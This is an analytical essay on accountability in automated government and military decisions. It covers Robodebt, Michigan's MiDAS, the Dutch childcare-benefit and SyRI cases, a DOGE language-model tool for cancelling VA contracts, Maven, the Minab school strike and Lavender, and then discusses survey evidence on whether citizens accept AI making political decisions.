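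A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in 2022, which examined who had designed the scheme and how it had treated people. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the cabinet proposal did not mention it. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, told Holmes that officials had described averaging as established practice. She rejected this as untrue, according to the Goulburn Post. She also found that another minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the debts with statistics that he knew could not be right.

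Holmes recommended that the authorities consider prosecuting or suing several people, whose names she kept confidential. The public service commissioner later found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. Taxpayers paid most of the cost. The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

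### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had already made much the same mistake. Its unemployment agency, short of money after the 2008 recession, bought a US$47 million computer system called MiDAS and began using it to rule on fraud in October 2013. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024).

MiDAS also spread people's earnings evenly over longer periods. When the result did not match what a claimant had reported, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum. Like Robodebt and the Child Benefit scheme, MiDAS applied a few fixed rules to records that could not support the conclusions. None of the steps in MiDAS required machine learning.

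A state review found that 93% of the fraud findings MiDAS made without human involvement were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). An earlier audit had found that only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals alone are weak evidence of how often the system was wrong, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. The review is better evidence because it also included people who had not appealed.

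InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings had proved false by the time of a later settlement. Blanchard, a lawyer, expected over 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals. If that estimate was right, many of the false findings probably came from cases in which staff had played some part, so human involvement alone was a poor safeguard.

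Many claimants also unknowingly lost their right to contest the decision. Auditors found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they missed the deadline to appeal. Collections did not stop immediately when a federal judge ordered the agency on 11 January 2017 to suspend them all. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had taken more than $14,000 from the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford worker, and that it continued to take about $200 from each weekly pay cheque after the order.

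Michigan argued for years that the people it had wrongly accused could not claim damages. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could, and the state settled for $20 million that October. Not all of them could claim a share of the settlement (Michigan Public, 2022).

### Two Dutch cases

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning when it pursued parents who received childcare benefit. From 2013 a model gave applications a risk score and learned from earlier cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff checked the applications with high scores by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

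The model influenced whom the authority investigated, but not what happened after that. If staff found a mistake, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. This "all or nothing" rule came from the authority's strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. A perfectly fair model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the rule would still have ruined some of the families investigated.

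Parents, their lawyers, two persistent members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the affair. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government of Mark Rutte resigned the next month. This was a very clear case of political accountability, though voters made Rutte's party the largest again two months later and he led the next government. The data protection regulator also fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state.

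People often confuse this affair with SyRI, a separate system that combined government records to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The social affairs ministry devised SyRI in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). Civil liberties groups sued. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, filed a brief warning that SyRI particularly endangered the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law.

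On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The government had refused to disclose the risk model or the factors it used, so the judges could not check whether the model treated poor or immigrant neighbourhoods unfairly. They objected to a power that nobody could check and did not need proof that it had wrongly accused anyone, which makes SyRI the only case here in which a court acted on something like the republican argument. The judgment is therefore not evidence of how accurate SyRI was.

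### A tool that helped

In the best-documented success, social workers still made the decisions. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a risk model in American child protection, where teams must decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. Teams could see a score predicting the child's risk for a random selection of reports, and worked as before on the rest. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by roughly 30% among children whose teams could see the score, and the gap between black and white children's contact with the service narrowed.

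Random selection matters because it should have made the two groups of children otherwise alike. If an agency had only compared injuries before and after buying the tool, it could not have separated the tool's effect from that of a new manager or a quieter year.

Grimon and Mills found that the teams often departed from the model's score, so their improvement did not come from obeying it. Notes of the teams' discussions suggest that having the score let them concentrate on details in the report that the model lacked, which is what advocates of human review hope for. However, the trial covered one kind of decision in one place, and serious injuries are rare, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 30%. A drop in injuries also does not settle whether the state should score families at all.

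### Cancelling contracts with a language model

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs was looking for contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from DOGE, the cost-cutting office then associated with Elon Musk, wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable" if they could be cancelled. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025), by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, is based on the program's code and the list it produced.

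The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which is a few pages, though contracts can be far longer. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". It also produced false values, so that contracts worth as little as $35,000 were listed at $34 million. One contract on the list was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

The department replied that its staff had reviewed every contract before cancelling any, and Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output. The department later cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. It has not disclosed what its reviewers read or how many labels they rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those contracts it would have kept without the model.

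The more important power was writing the prompt, the instructions to the model, which defined the services that count as essential to veterans' care. Congress, doctors and veterans might all have had views on that question, but an engineer with no background in health care answered it in a few sentences. In a traditional rule, the department's lawyers would at least have reviewed such a definition. The public learned of this one only because journalists obtained the code and the engineer was willing to talk.

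### Who owns Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts review the military's enormous stock of drone video. After Google withdrew, Palantir became the main supplier, and it owns the software, now called the Maven Smart System. The Department of War pays to use the software and decides who may use it and for what. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract that opened the system to thousands of users in five of the military's large commands.

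Maven has since spread fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget by the end of the fiscal year. The ceiling on its contract had already passed $1 billion. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). A later defence secretary who wanted to drop Palantir would have to retrain most of a large army's planners, which gives the firm influence that is not set out in its contract.

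Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 342 a day on average. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, about 15 officers working eight-hour shifts could have checked every target. So the pace of the campaign did not by itself make careful review impossible, except in the first few days.

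Stanley's number measures how much the military hit, without showing how often the targets were correct. There is little public evidence on accuracy, and it is old. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Image recognition has improved since then, and identifying an object is only one step in choosing a target. Nobody outside the government can say how accurate Maven is today, or how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes.

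Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time for "meaningful verification of targets". In the same article, the head of Palantir's British business said it is up to militaries to decide how they use such tools. Militaries do hold that authority, but a company that promotes its product for its speed has some influence over how fast its customers work.

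### The school in Minab

A US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school on the first day of the war. Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 adults among the dead, and most other counts are slightly lower. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

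Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A different surveillance tool detected the change, but the finding never reached the targeting database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analyst had questioned the database entry as early as 2019. Senator Kaine (2026), citing press reports, asked Hegseth why officials kept revalidating the school as a military target after that.

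The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed software alerts that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, as Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two anonymous sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. The department has not confirmed this account. If it is accurate, automation bias does not explain the failure, because the commanders overrode a correct warning from the software.

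The alert was only advisory. If the platform had blocked every target with old data until an analyst checked it again, a commander in a hurry would have had to order someone to lift the block. That would have caused some delay on the first day, but it would also have left a record of who gave the order.

It is still unknown whether AI helped put the school on that day's list. According to Defense One (2026), Claude, which the department has since ordered out of its systems, was part of Maven. That does not show that either was used to select this target. Central Command would not tell The Washington Post (2026) whether AI had played a role. Former officials blamed people throughout the targeting chain rather than an algorithm, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), summarizing Semafor's reporting. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*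 concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part.

Their explanation is plausible, because the false entry was years older than any of these language models. But if Maven lengthened the first day's target list, it may still have contributed indirectly, by giving officers more to check and a stronger reason to skip the alerts. Maven's records could probably settle the question if they show where the school ranked, who opened its file and for how long.

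Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old intelligence is enough to show that the military failed to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. On that view, it makes no legal difference whether a person or a program passed along the bad data.

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment pointed to a US strike. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally carry out a third, much fuller stage after a strike of this importance, but by early July nobody had asked them to. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced that stage and needed more time because the mistakes went back years. Other sources recalled that the agency's director had lost his job after a similar assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about an earlier attack on Iran's nuclear sites.

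An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation in April, and Central Command kept it. In June, some senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July, others demanded the complete report within a week, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in mid-October that Hegseth's advisers had delayed publication until after the 3 November midterm elections. Trump has said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

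### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. His article relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

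By their account, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, found roughly 90% of them correct and then let officers treat the list almost as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, 26 officers could review all 37,000 names in a single eight-hour shift. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

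Who died also depended on other rules. The officers said that early in the war, commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Lavender did not set those limits. The officers also said that the army often struck men at home because they were easier to find there. One source said that the people who trained Lavender had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to some civil defence workers, which would have taught the system to mark similar people.

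The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

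Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they disagree about how much that person checked. Neither the statement nor the article is conclusive about this. The statement describes what the rules require, which is weak evidence of what tired officers did in October 2023. The officers described their own work, and some incriminated themselves, which makes their accounts more credible. But they were few and anonymous, and a journalist chose what to print. No court or independent inspector has published an examination of the system or its logs.

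### Who held which power

The table sets out who held each power, as far as the evidence shows. For Lavender it follows the officers' account.

| | Set the rules | Advised | Decided | Stopped it, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials and ministers | Data matching | The system, unless the person disproved the debt | Federal Court |
| MiDAS | The agency and its contractors | Data matching | The system, sometimes staff | Courts and the agency |
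| Dutch childcare benefit | Parliament and the tax authority | Risk model | Tax officials | Courts and ministers |
| SyRI | Ministry and parliament | Risk model | Investigators | District court |
| Child protection trial | The agency | Risk model | Social workers | The agency |
| Veterans' contracts | Engineer who wrote the prompt | Language model | Department staff | Department leaders |
| Minab | Commanders who let officers skip the alerts | Intelligence analysts; Maven's part is unknown | Commanders | The same commanders |
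| Lavender | Commanders and the system's trainers | Lavender | Intelligence officers | The same commanders |

Somebody outside the agency could eventually stop the system in the benefits cases, even if it took four years, but in the two wars the people who could have stopped it were the same people who wanted the targets.

### How each field finds its mistakes

People who receive a letter with a wrong benefits decision usually know that it is wrong, and they can complain, appeal, find a lawyer or call a newspaper. Thousands of others receive the same letter, so a reporter or an auditor can find a pattern. Royal commissions can compel ministers to testify, and judges can order an agency to disclose its files.

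Agencies can still obstruct challenges to these systems. Michigan sent its notices where people would not see them, and the Dutch government did not tell a court how SyRI worked. Australia's tribunals reached the right answer years before the public did. But civil claimants have several routes, so if one is blocked, another may work.

Few of these routes exist in war. People killed in a strike cannot appeal, and their families may never learn what intelligence led to it. American courts have generally refused to hear foreign civilians' claims over military operations. The evidence is classified, and the force that made the mistake usually investigates it. A defence ministry has good reasons for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew how Maven ranks targets could hide from it or feed it false signals. But that is a much weaker reason to withhold a finding that somebody ignored a warning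 that the data was old.

The remaining ways to hold agencies and armed forces accountable are mostly outside the legal system. The Minab attack became known because many children died in one place, missile fragments and satellite pictures were publicly available, and officials talked to reporters. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the morning of the attack from video, open records and interviews. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that a man an army killed at home was a schoolteacher, targeted because of the contacts in his phone.

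US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm has shrunk from ten members to one, The Intercept (2026) reports. In May Admiral Cooper told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". However, an official told The Intercept that hundreds of cases from Iran were waiting, so the low number mainly reflects how little had been investigated, rather than how accurate the strikes were. The Pentagon's inspector general was still at work and reported on 13 May that the department had failed to carry out its plan to reduce civilian harm, according to an opinion article in ScheerPost (2026).

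Discovering a failure sooner also does not always mean that people are held accountable sooner. Robodebt took four years to stop, and the inquiry then named ministers. The military understood the main cause of the Minab strike within days but had named nobody by mid-October.

### The cases nobody investigates

Royal commissions investigate systems that have failed, so the civil cases above are a poor sample for estimating how often automated decisions go wrong. They do show how such systems fail and that the failures can be enormous. Mistakes in people's favour are especially easy to miss, because someone who receives too much money rarely takes the agency to court.

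Public evidence about the use of these systems in war is partly skewed in the opposite direction. Officials announce how many targets their software helped to strike but classify the reports on what went wrong, while reporters and human rights groups look for the worst incidents. The public hears about 13,000 reported successes and a strike on one school, but has no way to learn about the cases in between.

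Checking a random sample would help in both fields. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, an inspector who examines 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, whether or not anyone has complained. A benefits office could do this every month at little cost. In a military, security-cleared officers from outside the command could re-examine 300 strikes against later intelligence and report the results privately to a legislative committee. If each strike took one officer two days, a team of ten would need about three months.

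## What citizens say they accept

Randomly checking a system's decisions can show how often it is wrong, but researchers have to ask people to find out whether the public would accept the system even if it were always right. The best studies of this question are survey experiments, in which everyone reads about much the same decision but the researchers vary who makes it.

### The same budget, three decision-makers

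Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, gave 572 people a short text and the same pie chart of how the European Union divides its annual budget. One group read that EU politicians decided the budget, another that an AI system decided it alone, and the third that an AI system proposed it and politicians passed it.

The participants then rated input, throughput and output legitimacy on five-point scales. The input measure used statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process". The throughput measure covered whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. The output measure covered whether the budget would achieve its goals and whether participants accepted it. The table shows how far each arrangement with AI scored below politicians acting alone.

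| | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Throughput | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Output: achieves its goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Output: people accept it | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

People thought worse of the AI's budget than of the politicians', although the two were identical. Starke and Lünich had expected the opposite, partly because computers have a reputation for objectivity. The finding casts doubt on Sætra's claim that citizens can judge a machine by its results, because participants' opinion of the budget depended on who they thought had produced it. But they were only guessing how well the budget would work, and a long record of good results might have changed their minds.

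The politicians did badly too, scoring about 1.9 out of 5 on input. The participants were unpaid volunteers from a German-language panel, and most had degrees. They answered in April 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used a similar design in *With AI through the energy crisis?* for a more local decision, where to build wind farms. Their 1,205 participants matched the German population by age, sex and education. Either an AI system or a council of citizens proposed the sites, and a regional authority gave the final approval in both versions. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input, with no detectable difference on throughput or output. Any real difference in how fair people found the process is probably no more than about a tenth of a point.

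That is a good result for AI, because German planners do not routinely use citizens' councils, and the gap might have been smaller against an ordinary planning process. But the study did not test AI deciding alone, and it dates from the summer of 2022. Support for wind power also had a far larger effect on whether people accepted the decision (0.63, standardised) than the choice between AI and the council did (0.02).

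Half of the participants also read a quotation from the economics minister, Robert Habeck, describing energy as a weapon. The quotation made them no more willing to accept AI, which is weak evidence against the idea that governments can win support for these systems by appealing to national security. The evidence is weak because Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and the other participants probably already saw energy as a security issue.

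In the budget experiment, people objected much less to AI when politicians had to approve its proposals. *Democracy and Technocracy in the Age of AI*, a 2026 chapter by Eri Bertsou and colleagues, suggests a reason. As Pournaras and colleagues summarise it, the chapter argues that human experts and AI both promise efficient, evidence-based decisions, but that AI can make it harder to understand or question those decisions, or to hold anyone accountable for them. People can at least question a politician who signs the budget. But the participants did not learn how closely the politicians checked the AI's proposals, so they may have accepted a safeguard that would do little in practice.

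### Helping politicians or replacing them

Direct polling on AI in politics shows a similar divide. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in Britain and Japan to rate two uses of AI from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). British respondents rated "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" 2.12 on average and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" 1.40. Nearly four in five of them gave the second use the lowest rating. The Japanese averages were 2.48 and 2.21. The analysis left out people who answered "Don't know", which makes opinion look firmer than it is.

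The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, reports that people would rather have AI explain, translate and summarise while they make the decision than have it decide for them or represent them.

The best-known polls seem to contradict this. In 2019 IE University in Spain surveyed eight European countries and reported that 25% of people were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. According to NBC Washington, 51% of respondents in Europe and about 75% in China were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports that support passed 60% among Europeans aged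 25 to 34.

Support varied widely around the European average. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of people in Britain were against the idea, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. Support must therefore have been well above half in some other countries. If IE University spread its sample evenly, only about 250 people answered in each country, which gives a margin of error of about six points. Even with that margin, most people in Britain were against the idea, but Germany could have been evenly split.

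### What the wording does

| What people considered | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI in political decisions | Germany, published 2023 | About 15% in favour |
| Letting an AI make important decisions about running the country | Eight European countries, 2019 | 25% in favour |
| Fewer members of parliament, with their seats going to an AI | Europe, 2021 | 51% in favour |
| AI with 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians with 75% | One sample, published 2024 | Over 60% would approve |
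| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | Britain, 2024 | Nearly 80% "do not support at all" |

Support ranges from 15% to over 60%. Some of that variation reflects differences between countries and years, but question wording probably explains much of it. IE University changed its question between the surveys that found 25% and 51% support, so the rise is not a trend, although *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* describes a "growing acceptance" of technology. The 2021 version combined two proposals, to reduce the number of politicians and to give the vacated seats to an AI. Someone fed up with politicians could agree because of the first proposal. Most human members would presumably also have kept their seats, which is much less drastic than letting an AI run the country.

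Headlines then changed the meaning again by suggesting that Europeans wanted to replace their government, which nobody had asked them. Similarly, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* presented a willingness to let AI make decisions as a preference for AI over politicians, though a person could easily hold the first view without the second.

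*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites the study in which over 60% of respondents would give AI a quarter of the weight. They may not have realised how much power this could give it. If the AI had 25 votes in an assembly with 75 politicians, and cast them all the same way, it would decide every question on which more than a third of the politicians disagreed with the rest. In most parliaments, that is nearly every controversial question.

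A concrete example can make people more accepting of AI. Lünich and colleagues cite the German survey in which only about 15% favoured AI in political decisions, but participants in their own German study hardly minded when AI proposed sites for wind farms. The researchers suggest that people are sceptical of the general idea but more pragmatic about a particular problem. It may also have helped that officials kept the final say.

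Elections are a harder test of public acceptance than surveys because votes have consequences. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, a candidate ran for office as an "AI mayor". According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, support fell in later elections. This is only one city, but the result does not suggest that familiarity alone will increase support.

### Who should write the rules

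In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether people would rather leave AI to governments or to technology firms, which a poll about replacing politicians does not measure. In December 2025, they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between two proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered to people's choices.

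People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms, but only by about three points, and this preference appeared for policing and warfare but not for the workplace. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, while those in Brazil slightly preferred firms and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. About 39% of the participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same without them.

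This is useful but indirect evidence on the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Hegseth could cite the preference for governments to write the rules on AI in warfare. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should write the rules for a whole field, not whether a supplier may refuse a use that the law allows. A voter could want Congress to regulate military AI and still be glad that Anthropic refused in the meantime. The larger preference for safety also complicates Hegseth's case. On the overall figures, people would choose a safety proposal from firms about nine points more often than an innovation proposal from governments.

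Opinion on autonomous weapons themselves seems to depend heavily on the circumstances. Michael Horowitz found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons if other countries were doing so, and more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. The study is old, but it is a good reason to distrust polls that ask only whether people support or oppose "killer robots". A campaigner for a ban and a weapons manufacturer could each get a majority for their side by choosing which circumstances to mention.

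### Distrust of politicians

IE University's own researchers doubted that their results reflected trust in AI. Diego Rubio told the World Economic Forum (2019) that the finding "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians". Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) quoted Oscar Jonsson, who pointed to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". The university's *European Tech Insights* found in 2023 that 68% of Europeans wanted governments to restrict AI, which fits this explanation better than the idea that half of them trusted AI to serve in parliament.

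DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, in *Ad Machina*, tested the explanation directly. In the summer of 2024 they asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Donald Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully present Powell to anyone as either their own party's choice or the other party's.

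People who learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell were more willing to give his job to AI. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that support rose by over 45% among those whose view of Powell changed because of this information. Participants all received the same information about AI, so the change came from how they saw the person it would replace.

Pickering and colleagues found that people in Japan who trusted the government least were also the least keen to delegate decisions to machines, while in Britain trust in government made no clear difference. This seems to conflict with the idea that distrust drives people towards machines. However, it was only a correlation, so the American experiment is better evidence about causes. Both findings can also be true, because a person might want a machine to replace an opponent but trust it only if a decent government is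 running it.

If many people support AI mainly because they dislike whoever is in office, their support may not last. A Republican who would rather have an algorithm than a Democrat's appointee may want a human back once a Republican can appoint one, while Democrats may switch the other way. By then the agency may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

### Does acceptance give anyone the right to decide?

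If a clear majority, answering a fair question, said that an algorithm should decide benefit claims, it would be legitimate in the sense that people accepted it, but not necessarily in the sense that it had a right to decide. Starke and Lünich point out that the public might still see a fair, transparent and effective system as illegitimate. People can also approve of a system that treats some of them badly.

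The case for taking acceptance seriously rests on John Locke's argument, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can have political power over them without their consent. On this view, people have a right to choose who governs them, even if others think they have chosen badly. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", therefore also applies to critics of technocracy, such as a political theorist who overrules the public for its own good when it wants a machine to decide.

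People consent when they knowingly give someone a right that they could have withheld, as when they sign a contract. Answering a survey about a hypothetical algorithm gives nobody such a right, so it is not consent. A majority also cannot consent on behalf of the minority. Most people who answer a question about benefit claims may never claim benefits themselves, and the civilians a targeting system might kill usually live in another country, where they are not surveyed.

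A law passed by parliament is a better basis for authority than a survey, because people can debate the law beforehand, vote out those who passed it and have it repealed. Legislators can use surveys to learn what the public might support, but surveys cannot replace their vote.

A deeper objection is that people can accept their own domination. Pettit's slave might be content with a kind master and would still be unfree. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power is most effective when it prevents grievances by shaping what people want, so that they accept their place because they can imagine no alternative. If he is right, widespread acceptance may sometimes result from power, and in those cases it cannot justify that power. John Stuart Mill made a related argument in *On Liberty* (1859), that even a willing person should not be able to sell himself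 into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good.

Critics can easily abuse this argument to dismiss anyone who disagrees. A claimant may prefer a machine because caseworkers have humiliated her, and it would be insulting to tell her she has merely learned to accept her domination. Sparks and Jayaram would say she has a good reason. Republicans can respect her preference by asking what she could do if she changed her mind. Her acceptance should count for more if she knows how the system works, could ask for a person instead and can appeal, and for much less if she has no other way to get her money.

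A small experiment found that people can become more accepting of a decision even when the decision doesn't change. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but using the display made them see the decisions as more legitimate and increased their trust and their understanding of other people's views.

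Fulay hopes that such tools will help people accept fair decisions that go against them, which every democracy needs. If the participants learned why their neighbours disagreed with them, they had a good reason to think better of the outcome. But a benefits agency could show a similar display to families whose payments it had wrongly stopped, and they might come to see the decision as more legitimate even though the display did nothing to get their money back.
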